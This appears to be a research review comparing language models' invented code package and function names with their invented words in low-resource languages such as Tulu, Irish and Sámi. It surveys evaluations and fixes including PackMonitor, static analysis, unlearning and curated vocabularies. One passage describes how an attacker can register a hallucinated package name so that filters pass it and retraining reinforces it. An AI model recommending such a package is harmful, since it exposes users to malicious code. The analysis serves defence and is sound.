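Later results are mostly similar. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025), none of the models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, produced a compile-time error in Python or JavaScript. Python checks little besides syntax before it runs a program, so this is good evidence that the models' Python syntax was correct. Some of the models made more errors in Go, but Go's compiler also rejects calls to missing functions and unused variables, so many of those errors may not have been syntax errors.

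The compiler for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, checks names and data types as well as syntax. According to *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), syntax errors caused only 9.0% of compilation failures on one set of problems and 4.9% on another.

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) has a less favourable result. When models worked without a compiler, syntax errors were the most common type and made up about a third of all errors. The models also made basic mistakes, such as writing in Python or C++ instead of the required language, or returning no code. With access to a compiler, they made 75.5% fewer syntax errors and 86.8% fewer references to things the compiler couldn't find.

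### Why syntax is easier to learn than names

Every Python program uses the same small set of rules. Python has 35 reserved words, such as `if` and `return`, while PyPI lists about 857,000 packages, each with its own functions. A model can learn how to close a bracket from any Python program. But it can learn the names of a library's functions only from programs that use that library, and a rare function may appear in ten or fewer of them.

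Syntax also depends mostly on text already in the model's context. If the line so far contains an open bracket, the model has to close it, whatever the program does. But nothing in a new pandas script shows that the function for saving a table is `to_csv` and not `write_csv`.

A model that has learned how to call functions can call one it has never seen. But it can't infer from the names it knows that another function exists, as the missing `to_sas` in pandas shows. Tian and colleagues add that models can lose track of which variables a long program has defined, and that nothing checks the names for consistency as the model writes.

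If this explanation is right, models should also make syntax errors in programming languages with little code, and they do. Most of GPT-4o's failures in two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, were syntax errors. Giagnorio and colleagues counted 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit repositories on GitHub in July 2025, compared with 21.5 million for Python. Further training on the little code available raised open models' scores on the hardest problems from at most about 1% to about 15%, and an extra step to restore their ability to follow instructions raised the scores above 25%. A program has to be syntactically valid to pass, so the models must have learned a good part of the syntax from code in about 2,400 repositories.

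Scarcity isn't the only cause. Sharma and Chopra link models' failure to learn the syntax of Whitespace, one of the deliberately strange programming languages they tested, to how little code exists in it. But by their count, GitHub has 125 repositories tagged with Whitespace and only 86 tagged with Befunge-98, where syntax was less of an obstacle. The best model solved 11.2% of the problems in Befunge-98 when it could see its error messages, and no model solved any in Whitespace. The prompts included full documentation for both languages. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, so patterns learned from other languages probably help little.

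### Plurals of made-up nouns

Linguists use the wug test to find out whether someone knows a rule or has only memorised words. Jean Berko introduced it in a 1958 study of children, who heard "This is a wug" and then had to complete the sentence "Now there are two ___". Nobody had taught them the word "wugs", so those who said it must have formed it themselves.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave a version of this test to six models and 160 adults, 40 native speakers each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They made up 30 nouns per language by changing the first consonant of a real word, as in "sottle" and "rospital". They then wrote prompts in which, for example, a sottle appeared in the garden yesterday and another one today, and asked for the word that follows "Now there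 are two".

The models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT. BERT, an older model, got almost everything wrong, perhaps because of the test's format. It fills in blanks, normally with one token each, and its vocabulary has no single token for "sottles". The other five did about as well as people overall.

The table's complexity score comes from a database of grammatical features. It is higher for languages that must mark more distinctions, such as gender and number, and that do so with endings instead of separate words. The last column ranks the languages by the models' accuracy.

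| Language | Speakers (millions) | Complexity | People's accuracy (%) | Models' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 488 | 0.41 | 95.7 | 1 |
| English | 1,500 | 0.29 | 84.8 | 2 |
| Greek | 12 | 0.49 | 94.8 | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 | 0.42 | 90.9 | 4 |

Four of the models got every Spanish plural right, and Mistral got every English one right. The difference between models and people was statistically significant only in English, where the models did better. But many of the people's mistakes had nothing to do with grammar, such as typing errors, writing "computer" for "fomputer" or answering "yes". The researchers counted all of these as wrong, so the models may have done better only because they made fewer mistakes of this kind.

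The models' mistakes often resembled people's. Both sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", by analogy with "fungi", where the researchers expected "sunguses". "Sungus" has no established plural, so this is barely an error. Both also wrote "lutys" for "luties" and, in Catalan, *fronjes* for *fronges*. These sound the same as the correct forms, so they break only a spelling rule.

A model also gave *claques* instead of *claces* as the plural of the made-up Catalan noun *claça*. It had applied a real rule to the wrong letter. Catalan changes c to qu in some plurals, such as *vaques* ("cows") from *vaca*, but it doesn't change ç to qu.

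Each made-up noun is one letter away from a real one, so a model could get "sottles" by copying "bottles" without knowing any general rule. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a stricter test with a token that never occurred in the models' training text. The researchers gave the token internal values similar to those of real words and varied only the part that reflects whether a word begins with a vowel sound. Three models then translated a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." that ended with this token.

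As the researchers moved the token towards a vowel sound, all three models shifted strongly from "a" towards "an". The models had never seen the token, so they can't have memorised the right article for it. This is good evidence that models learn at least some of English grammar as general rules.

### Speakers, text and complexity

Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the number of people who speak a language predicts models' accuracy better than the language's complexity does. They predicted the models' answers from each measure separately and compared the results using the AIC, a measure of fit that is lower for better predictions. The AIC was 277.9 for the number of speakers and 290.7 for the complexity score.

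Four languages are too few to settle this. The version that fitted best used community size, complexity and an interaction between them. It predicts that models will do better in the more complex of two languages with equally large communities. But with four adjustable numbers and only four languages to fit, it could match each language's average almost regardless of the real causes. The odd prediction may only reflect that models did better in Greek than in Catalan, and better in Spanish than in English.

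The complexity score covers a language's whole grammar, but the test involved only plurals. An earlier study of six languages by Dang, Raviv and Galke found that complexity did predict accuracy, especially when measured by how predictable a language's word forms are.

The number of speakers is also a rough guide to the amount of training text. Pantelidou and colleagues point out that Basque has about 800,000 speakers and Swahili 150 million, but the Basque Wikipedia has six times as many articles. The translation test in *M-GATE* gives better evidence because it covers 29 languages and uses each one's share of a large collection of web pages. The correlation between the logarithm of that share and the average translation score was 0.86. Maltese scored much higher than its small share would predict, perhaps because it is an official language of the European Union, which produces many translations.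 The test measures whether meaning survives translation, so it is stronger evidence that training text matters in general than that it matters for grammar.

### Teaching models Tulu in a prompt

Tulu is a language of southern India with over 2 million speakers but very little text online. It is related to Kannada, which has far more speakers and text. Models asked to write Tulu tend to write Kannada instead.

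In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) tried to fix this without further training. They had the models write Tulu in Latin letters, because Gemini 2.0 Flash usually answered in Kannada when the prompt was in Kannada script. When they gave the models only a simple instruction to respond in Tulu, 18% of the grammar was correct in their development tests, and 80% of the answers contained Kannada words from a list of 50.

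The final prompt, about 2,800 tokens long, tells the model that it is a native Tulu speaker and bans the 50 Kannada words, giving a Tulu word for each, such as *yān* instead of *naanu* for "I". It then sets out verb forms, case endings and word order, gives 10 to 15 sample questions with answers, and tells the model to check its answer against the rules. In the development tests, the prompt raised grammatical accuracy to 85% and cut the share of answers with Kannada words to 5%.

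The table shows the results on 100 new questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct grammar, simple prompt | Correct grammar, full prompt | Kannada words, simple prompt | Kannada words, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 85 | 75 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 82 | 80 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 78 | 82 | 6 |

The explanation of the grammar seems to have improved accuracy the most. Adding it raised accuracy in the development tests from 18% to 65%, while the list of banned words added only 2 points. Accuracy then rose from 67% to 85% in the version that introduced the final check, but that version also had fuller grammar tables and more examples. When Devadiga and Chopra removed only the check, each model's accuracy fell by only 2 points. Examples could not replace the rules, since 20 examples without any grammar gave 58% accuracy.

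The measures somewhat favour the full prompt, because the program that scored the grammar used the same rules as the prompt, and the Kannada count covered only the words that the prompt had banned. But three native speakers also found the grammar much better with the full prompt, giving it an average rating of 4.3 out of 5, up from 2.1. They didn't know which prompt had produced each answer, although they had helped to write the grammar rules. They rated fluency lower, at 3.6, and the answers often sounded translated.

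Devadiga and Chopra sorted the errors in 200 answers into six types:

| Type of error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong level of formality | 25 |
| Over-applied word formation | 22 |
| Verb agreement | 18 |
| Case endings | 15 |
| Unnatural switching between languages | 12 |
| Cultural mistakes | 8 |

A learner with a short grammar book can be expected to over-apply its rules. Devadiga and Chopra documented 15 common verbs in full, one of which has 48 forms. For any other verb, the model had to extend the patterns it had seen, like a child who says "goed". The errors in agreement and case endings look more like broken rules than over-applied ones, though some may come from using a real ending in the wrong place.

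The Kannada words are a different problem because they are real words in the wrong language. Models can also carry grammar from one language to another. In the South Sámi translation, the model used the word for "one" like the English "a".

### Noticing errors in 30 languages

The Tulu study and the plural test both used older models. The broadest test of newer models is the grammar part of *M-GATE*, but it measures whether models notice errors, not how many they make. For each of 30 languages, linguists wrote 100 sentences, half of them with an error. The models had to say, yes or no, whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

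The best of the 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Claude Fable 5 was the only other model above 0.3, and the median was −0.02. Letting a model reason before answering usually raised its score. GPT-5.5 rose from −0.07 to 0.18, but Mistral Small 4 fell by 0.28.

These scores make the models look much worse at grammar than they are. The linguists kept only sentences that had fooled at least two of five panel models, and the researchers then chose the hardest. Some of the panel models were also among the 53 tested, and they scored especially badly. On a sample of valid sentences that hadn't gone through this final selection, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. Each language also has its own set of difficult sentences, so the scores don't show which languages the models know best.

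Many of the errors are ones that native speakers make, and some come from over-applying a rule. One Finnish sentence uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand", but the correct form is *Thaimaahan*. Finnish words that end in a long vowel often take -seen, as in *vapaaseen*, from *vapaa* ("free"), but *maa* ("land") takes -han. Three of the five models used to choose the sentences got this one wrong. If Finns often write *Thaimaaseen*, the models have probably read it many times.

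Models were more likely to miss an error than to flag a correct sentence. On average they flagged only 44% of the sentences that had errors. This matters for people who use them as proofreaders, but a model that misses an error doesn't necessarily make it in its own writing. Copilot, for example, made very few spelling and inflection errors when it wrote Bokmål for the Norwegian Language Council's test.

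### Rules that no speaker has

The evidence shows that models break real rules and apply them in the wrong places, but there is no good evidence that they make up rules of their own. In the wug test, one model gave *famílics* as the plural of the made-up Catalan noun *famí*, although Catalan has no plural ending -lics. But this was a single form, and nothing suggests that the model used the ending again.

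Small research models come closer to inventing grammar. Spanish verbs such as *poner* ("to put") have an irregular stem in *pongo* and *ponga* but not in *pones*. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested models trained only to produce Spanish verb forms. They learned the pattern, but none extended it to made-up verbs the way 107 Spanish speakers had in an earlier experiment. However, these models are far simpler than a chatbot, and differing from speakers doesn't show that they follow a consistent new rule.

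Models do invent labels for grammar. Linguists who document a language write a label or translation under each part of a word, such as PST for the past tense. GlossLM, a model that does this automatically, sometimes wrote labels or translations that were not in its training examples. *CWoMP* (2026) reports a rate of 0.42% for Nyangbo, a language of Ghana, and 44.84% for Gitksan, a Canadian language for which GlossLM had only a few sentences. In one case, it wrote PST.UW instead of PST.UNW. Some of the new labels and translations may have been right, since so few examples can't contain everything. The wrong ones are more like invented package names than invented rules, because they are missing from a list.

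A model will also follow false grammar rules that someone else made up. Devadiga and Chopra gave Gemini a version of the Tulu prompt that swapped two case endings, reversed gender agreement and gave incorrect verb forms. Gemini's grammatical accuracy fell from 85% to 38%. It had scored 60% with no grammar rules, so it must have followed at least some of the false ones. A mistake in a grammar description could therefore spread through everything a model writes with it.

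A researcher could look for invented rules by collecting a model's errors in a language such as Tulu and checking whether the same wrong ending appears on many words. The ending would also have to be absent from the prompt and from related languages such as Kannada. Speakers from several regions would need to judge the results, because an ending that sounds invented in one town may be normal in another.

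## Holding a model to a list of what exists

Package names have a complete public list and words have dictionaries, so an obvious remedy for invented ones is to give the model the list. Researchers have tried this for code and for several human languages. If the same remedy works for both, that is some evidence that the failures are alike, but the strength of that evidence depends on the remedy. A program that blocks everything not on a list will remove invented names whatever caused them, whereas supplying a model with words or functions helps only if it didn't know them well enough.

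### Blocking a name while the model writes it

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that makes it impossible for a model to write a nonexistent Python package name after `pip install`. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of the next token:

1. A parser reads the output as it appears and separates explanations from code. It does nothing until a line of code contains `pip install`.
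2. The program then compares the characters written so far with 706,618 names from PyPI. It stores these as an automaton, a network in which each character leads to a new state and some states mark the end of a complete name.
3. It checks which tokens would leave the beginning of at least one real name, and sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The model can write a space or line break only after a complete name. If the command continues, the program starts again with the next name.

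The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. If an allowed token v originally had probability p(v), its new probability is p(v) divided by the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens. For example, suppose the list contained only `requests`, `requests-cache` and `requests-oauthlib`, and a model had written `pip install requests-`. The probabilities in this example are made up.

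| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `retry` | 0.60 | 0 |
| `cache` | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `oauth` | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The program keeps the token `oauth` because `lib` can still complete the name. The model can therefore never start a name that has no real ending. Spracklen described this problem as models pinning themselves in a corner. But the program only ensures that the name is real, not that the package is suitable. The user probably needed a package that repeats failed requests, and the model will now usually recommend `requests-cache`, which saves copies of earlier responses.

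Liu and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,000 automatically generated requests each.

| Model | Invented, of all names (%) | With PackMonitor (%) | Time, compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 8.39 | 0 | 1.13 times |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 | 0 | 1.24 times |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 3.25 | 0 | 1.07 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 | 0 | 1.28 times |
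| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | 0 | 1.08 times |

The zeros follow from the design, because the model can write only names on PyPI's list, and a name counts as invented only if it isn't on that list. They show that the program works as intended. When the models were asked to check their own answers, between 1.95% and 7.55% of the names were still invented. Further training on correct examples cut DeepSeek Coder's rate from 16.14% to 2.66% on another set of tasks, but its score on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

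PackMonitor didn't change any model's HumanEval score, but this is weak evidence that it does no harm, because HumanEval problems require short functions and are unlikely to lead a model to write an install command. The study didn't measure whether the packages named under PackMonitor were right for the task, and blocking a model's first choice could lead it to name an unsuitable one.

Holding the model to the list adds little time. The paper reports an extra 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer, though its own figures for CodeLlama show an increase of 0.58 seconds. Building the automaton takes 4.4 seconds for a list of this size, but the program does this only once and then loads a saved copy in under a tenth of a second.

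PackMonitor covers only names that follow `pip install`. Spracklen and colleagues found install commands in only about 7% of the output in their 2024 study, and a programmer can also take an invented name from an import line or an explanation. The list also has to be current. PyPI has since grown to about 857,000 names, so a model restricted to the older list couldn't recommend roughly 150,000 newer packages. Because the method needs the model's token probabilities, the company that runs a chatbot can add it but an ordinary user can't.

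### Checking code without running it

Functions and parameters are harder to check against a list than packages, partly because Python often doesn't determine what kind of object a variable holds until the program runs. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested how well static analysis, which checks code without running it, can find invented functions and parameters in code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They used Mypy and Pyright, two tools that check data types, and a grammar generated from the descriptions inside each library.

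The tools flagged 14% to 85% of the library hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of problems. The researchers then checked 600 cases by hand to see whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged them for the right reason, and whether any static tool plausibly could. The table gives percentages.

| Problem set | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Possible in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
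| Odex | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

On Odex, about four in five flags pointed to something other than the actual error. A programmer who acted on such a flag might change the wrong line.

Missing packages were among the easiest errors to find, because a tool only has to look up a name. Wrong data types were harder. In one case, a model gave a list of pairs to NumPy's `random.choice`, which accepts only a one-dimensional list, but the type information that the tools use doesn't include this restriction.

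The grammar did worse than Pyright, missing some invented names and rejecting some real ones. It missed `punctuation_pattern`, an invented parameter, because it recognised only calls that begin with the library's name. It rejected `tf.int32`, a real part of the TensorFlow library, because the descriptions didn't mention it.

Some of the supposed inventions have other explanations. Unclear instructions caused more than a third of the sampled cases in Odex and BigCodeBench, such as a request that mentioned a "Dataset" without specifying its type. The paper also gives `tf.Session` and `sklearn.externals` as examples of imaginary features, but both existed in older versions of their libraries.

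Finding errors also did little to make programs correct. When o3-mini used Pyright's warnings to repair Claude 3's code for DS-1000, the share of programs that ran rose from 73.1% to 80.3%, but the share that gave the right answer rose only from 42.7% to 44.3%. o3-mini did just as well without the warnings.

The researchers also used their grammar to block tokens as the model wrote, much as PackMonitor does. With three small models on three problem sets, the rate of imaginary features fell in six of the nine combinations and rose in three. The share of correct answers also fell in six, and the average time per answer rose from 22.3 to 34.8 seconds. Unlike PackMonitor's complete list, the grammar relied on descriptions with gaps, so it could block correct code and let invented parameters through.

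One request was for a horizontal stem plot, a chart of points on thin lines. The unrestricted model used a parameter that the installed version didn't have. When restricted by the grammar, the model used only real parameters but left out the one that makes the plot horizontal.

### Training a model against its own inventions

*LLM Ghostbusters* uses the list during training, so that the model doesn't need it afterwards. The method, called adaptive unlearning, starts with prompts that make a model invent packages. The model answers them, and a program compares each package name with PyPI. Training then treats three groups of tokens differently:

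- It makes real package names more likely.
- It makes invented names less likely, with slightly more weight (1.25, compared with 1 for each of the other groups).
- It keeps all other tokens close to what the original model would have written. An early version left this out, and the model became much worse at coding.

In the "adaptive" loop, once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues. This is meant to stop the model from just memorising which names to avoid for one exact prompt.

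The share of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek Coder model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, but the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

These results are promising but narrow. The researchers trained the models on 20 prompts chosen because they produced invented names, which is why the starting rates are so high. The 40 test prompts were new wordings of the same 20 tasks, so the test shows that the effect survives a change of wording, but not that the models invent fewer packages for tasks they haven't trained on.

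The training also rewards any name on PyPI, whether or not the package helps with the task. In one example, the invented names `wsgi` and `asgi` became very unlikely, while `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` became almost certain. `uvicorn` is a sensible choice for the task, but `wsgiref` is already part of Python's standard library, so nobody needs to install it.

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also change the model itself, but they edit a limited part of it.

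### When the invented name is on the list

After an attacker registers an invented name, a registry lookup finds the package, and PackMonitor lets the model recommend it once the name is on PackMonitor's list. Adaptive unlearning does worse because it moves the name from the group it suppresses to the group it reinforces. This trains the model to recommend the attacker's package, and nothing in the training loop would reveal the change.

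Such registrations seem rare so far, at about 1% of invented names over six months in Churilov's study. Using an older copy of the registry would leave out new attacks, but also every legitimate package published since. A company can instead give PackMonitor its own list of approved packages. That list would contain only packages someone has checked, but someone would have to maintain it.

Another option is to look at a package's history. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) presents a detector that gives each suspicious package a probability. The probability depends on whether the package is less than 180 days old, has only one release, or lacks an author or a proper description.

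The six models tested invented almost no packages on 189 ordinary programming tasks, so the study added 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries. Among the answers to those prompts, the detector flagged ten programs that a simple registry lookup would have passed. All ten were flagged because of two real packages, `pyzenith` and `chartcraft`.

`pyzenith` was new and had no author listed, so the detector gave it a 0.30 probability of being a problem. The researchers chose that starting value by judgement, as if they had seen 3 bad packages in 10. Each reviewed case changes it. One false alarm would lower it to 3/11, or 0.27, and twenty would lower it to 3/30, or 0.10.

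This is weak evidence that the method can catch an attack. The prompt included a request for "a library called pyzenith", so the models didn't invent the name. Hillah and colleagues also did not establish that either package was harmful, and say that both may be legitimate young projects. Having a person review a package that scores 0.30 is reasonable, but blocking every package with that score would block many safe new ones.

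### A fixed list of word parts

*CWoMP* presents the closest equivalent to PackMonitor in language research, a tool for labelling the parts of words. GlossLM, the earlier system that wrote many unfamiliar labels for Gitksan, wrote them far less often in six other languages.

| Language | Training sentences | Labels not in the training examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84 |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07 |
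| Natugu | 791 | 5.31 |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42 |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95 |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02 |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48 |

Apart from Gitksan, languages with more text didn't reliably have a lower rate of new labels. Arapaho had a higher rate than Nyangbo despite having almost 19 times as many sentences.

GlossLM spells out its labels piece by piece, so it can write any string, while CWoMP can only choose from a list of entries that each pair a word part with its label. For example, the Tsez word *ragäλin*, from a sentence meaning "Who licked the butter out of it?", has four parts: a marker of noun class, the verb "lick", a question marker and a marker of quoted speech.

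To label the word, CWoMP turns it into a list of numbers that also reflects the sentence and its translation, if there is one. Each entry has a similar list. At each step, CWoMP picks the entry that fits best, taking its earlier picks into account, and it stops when it picks an entry that means "end". It can't produce an unlisted label because it only picks from existing entries.

This removed every invented label but made little difference to accuracy in Gitksan. On a strict measure that counts everything after the first misalignment as wrong, GlossLM got 10.1% of the word parts right and CWoMP got 11.1%. The list came from the same 31 sentences, and on average 44.6% of the word parts in a test sentence weren't on it, so CWoMP had to give each of those some other label.

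The errors can also become harder to spot. In a Tsez sentence about a "rough man", the word for "rough" was missing from the list, and CWoMP labelled it "living". GlossLM labelled it correctly, although that label did not appear in its Tsez training examples. GlossLM also correctly labelled the English loanword "police" in a Gitksan sentence, which CWoMP could not do. CWoMP also lacked the right entry for the Uspanteko word for "grandmother", because it was spelled *tiit'* in the training sentences but *tit'* in the test.

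A linguist can fill such gaps by adding entries, which CWoMP can use without retraining. When the researchers added all the entries missing for the test sentences, accuracy in Gitksan rose to 14.8%. That is the most a better list could achieve with this model, since a linguist wouldn't know in advance exactly which entries to add.

The labels are mostly English or Spanish words and grammatical abbreviations that describe sentences people have already spoken or written. An invented label is therefore a mistake in the description, not a new Gitksan word. A system that writes Gitksan would have to produce the Gitksan words themselves.

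### Supplying words without enforcing them

In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini write new text in six Southeast Asian languages. Each prompt contained three texts by a native speaker and 300 dictionary words, 10% of them very common and the rest related to a topic. The models could choose which of the words to use, and nothing prevented them from using others.

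The table compares this with prompts that gave only the topic or only the three sample texts. Two speakers of each language rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Language | Words not in dictionary, topic only (%) | Samples only (%) | Samples and word list (%) | Fluency of paragraphs, samples only | Fluency, samples and word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Vietnamese | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.52 | 3.54 |
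| Javanese | 25.2 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 4.23 | 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 37.0 | 22.1 | 6.4 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Acehnese | 41.3 | 31.5 | 6.4 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| Hitu | 83.6 | 60.9 | 6.0 | 2.12 | 2.83 |

The 83.6% for Hitu is not a rate of invented words, because the dictionary has only 1,347 entries and must lack many real words, and because models often slip into a better-known language when they don't know the one requested. The measure also favours the word lists, since the supplied words came from the same dictionary used for scoring. The fluency ratings are better evidence, because a paragraph can consist almost entirely of dictionary words and still read badly. In Hitu, those ratings improved but stayed low.

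In Vietnamese, the word list made the text less natural. Speakers told Sinanta and colleagues that some supplied words were valid but uncommon, and that the dictionary lacked the everyday alternatives. In Javanese, the dictionary mainly covers the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, but the person judging the text spoke the Arekan dialect. In code, a rare function works as well as a common one if it does the right job, so a list of valid functions doesn't have this problem.

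Otherwise, the effect of the word lists resembled that of the documentation Jain and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which helped with rare functions but often misled the model about common ones. The word lists helped in the three languages the models knew least and did harm where the models already wrote well. This similarity is better evidence of a shared cause than the success of PackMonitor and CWoMP, because it suggests that missing knowledge is part of the problem in both code and language.

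### Languages that keep forming new words

None of the six languages in that study builds long words from many parts, the way Greenlandic does. A list of whole words would be much less practical for a language like that. Even in Tulu, one common verb has 48 forms. If 5,000 verbs had that many each, a complete list would need 240,000 entries for verbs alone. Compounds would add far more, since 10,000 nouns can form 100 million pairs, over a hundred times the number of packages on PyPI. Most of those pairs would never be useful, but nobody can predict which ones will be.

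A system that enforced an ordinary dictionary would therefore block correct endings, new compounds, names and loanwords. The North Sámi checker that changed the name Hijiri to Hiiri had a mild version of this problem, since a person can ignore a bad correction. A model restricted to words in the dictionary could never write the name.

The alternative is to list stems and endings and add rules for combining them. This covers far more words with far fewer entries, and would block *tendeann*, the Irish verb that GPT-4o made from the English "tend". But it would allow *gaothmhoill*, the smaller model's word for "windmill", because the word follows the rules of word formation even though it means "wind delay". The list would also have blocked *zú* ("zoo") before it entered the dictionary.

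A list works better for technical terms because each one refers to a particular thing and official bodies often choose a standard form. Access to Ireland's terminology database might have given the models *naoisil* for "nacelle", but it's unclear how many of the 73 invented words it would have prevented. It would not have helped with an ordinary verb like "tends".

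## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

Checking against a list of real names works better for packages than for words, so it is unclear whether invented names in code and invented words in a language are the same failure. The table compares the cases. Many of the harms in the last column are possible but unmeasured.

| Invented item | Text to learn from | Who decides what exists | How people notice | Who it harms |
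|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package name | Plenty for popular packages, little for obscure ones | The registry | The install fails, unless someone has registered the name | Whoever installs it |
| Function in a public library | From thousands of examples to almost none | The library's developers | The program stops at that line | The programmer, who loses time |
| Function in private code | None | The company's developers | The program stops at that line | The company's programmers |
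| Irish word | Little | Speakers, helped by dictionaries and a database of terms | Someone who knows Irish reads it | Learners and readers of translations |
| Norwegian word | Plenty | Speakers and the Language Council | Someone who knows Norwegian reads it | Pupils and other learners |
| Mixed-up Japanese character | Plenty | Speakers | A reader stumbles over it | Readers, slightly |
| English technical term | Plenty of English, little about the term | Specialists | A specialist reads it | Patients and readers of scientific papers |
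| Sámi word | 35 million words in North Sámi, 2 million in South Sámi | Speakers | One of a few fluent readers sees it | People who rely on proofreading tools |
| Greenlandic word | Very little | Speakers and the language authority | A fluent reader happens to visit the page | Wikipedia readers, and perhaps users of later models |

The clearer differences between code and human language are in who decides what exists and how people notice a mistake. The amount of training text does not distinguish them. A model's training data contains more South Sámi than it does of a company's private code, and far more Norwegian than code for most libraries.

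### The case for a single failure

The inventions look very similar in code and in human languages. Models extend real patterns, as CodeLlama did when it wrote `getReact` to go with `setReact`. Castilho and colleagues describe GPT-4o doing the same in Irish when it translated "we sequenced" as *shraitheamar*. It started from *sraith*, a noun meaning "series" or "sequence", and correctly added the past-tense ending and changed the first consonant. Models also merge real items, as in the package name `react-codeshift` and the Irish *gaothmhoill* ("wind delay") for "windmill".

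Models have the most trouble with rare items in both code and human languages. GPT-4o failed on most of the functions it had probably seen ten times or fewer, and gpt-oss-120b invented five Irish words for "tractor". Each model seems to have learned how people form such names or words without learning the correct one.

The errors in code and Irish are similar in form, but this is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. Models also extend patterns to build good new words, such as GPT-2's "IKEA-ness", and people extend them when they guess that pandas has a `to_sas` method. Extending and merging are the usual ways to make a plausible name, so they could appear in both code and Irish even if the errors had different causes.

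Rarity is better evidence of a link between the cases, but models do worse on almost anything rare. For example, they translate worse into languages with less text and make more syntax errors in new programming languages. A sharper test would compare one model's use of functions and Irish words that occur equally often in its training text. If the model invented function names and Irish words at similar rates, frequency would explain most of the problem. A large difference would suggest another cause, such as the difficulty of Irish word formation.

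A few cases don't fit this account. The Japanese mixture 勤勠 comes from two common words, and a vocabulary with whole characters would have prevented it even if the model had learned no more Japanese. The models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from faulty text. The argument for a single failure works best for packages, functions and most of the Irish words.

### Facts that no pattern predicts

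*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which presents the best-known theory of why models make things up, groups the cases differently. It separates matters that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can learn to spell from any correctly spelled sentence, but other people's birthdays don't help it work out the stranger's. OpenAI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, puts closing brackets in the same class as spelling and says that errors in both disappear as models grow.

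Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also count grammar among the things a model can learn in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature. They add that countries' capitals are arbitrary too, but models rarely get them wrong because the training text repeats them so often.

On this view, an invented function is more like an invented citation than like bad grammar. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, opens with the example of references to articles that don't exist. An invented title can be good English and suit its subject, so a reader has to check a catalogue to find out that nobody wrote the article. Invented technical terms are similar. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect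 Guard Group Buy".

### The bound in numbers

Kalai and colleagues start from the simpler task of judging whether an answer is valid. Half of the answers are correct ones from the training text, and half are random wrong ones. A language model can do this task because it gives every answer a probability. The researchers count an answer as accepted if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers.

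A model's error rate when it writes answers is provably at least about twice its error rate when it judges whether answers are correct. A model that misjudges 10% of answers will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes its own.

To apply this to arbitrary facts, they need to know how many facts the training text leaves out. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose a text gives Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's four times, and those of two other people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so about 20% of further mentions should be of people the text left out. A model that gives dates for those people has to guess, and will be right about once in 365 tries.

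The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where:

- s is the share of training examples whose question has an answer in the text exactly once.
- E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question.
- N is the number of training examples.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

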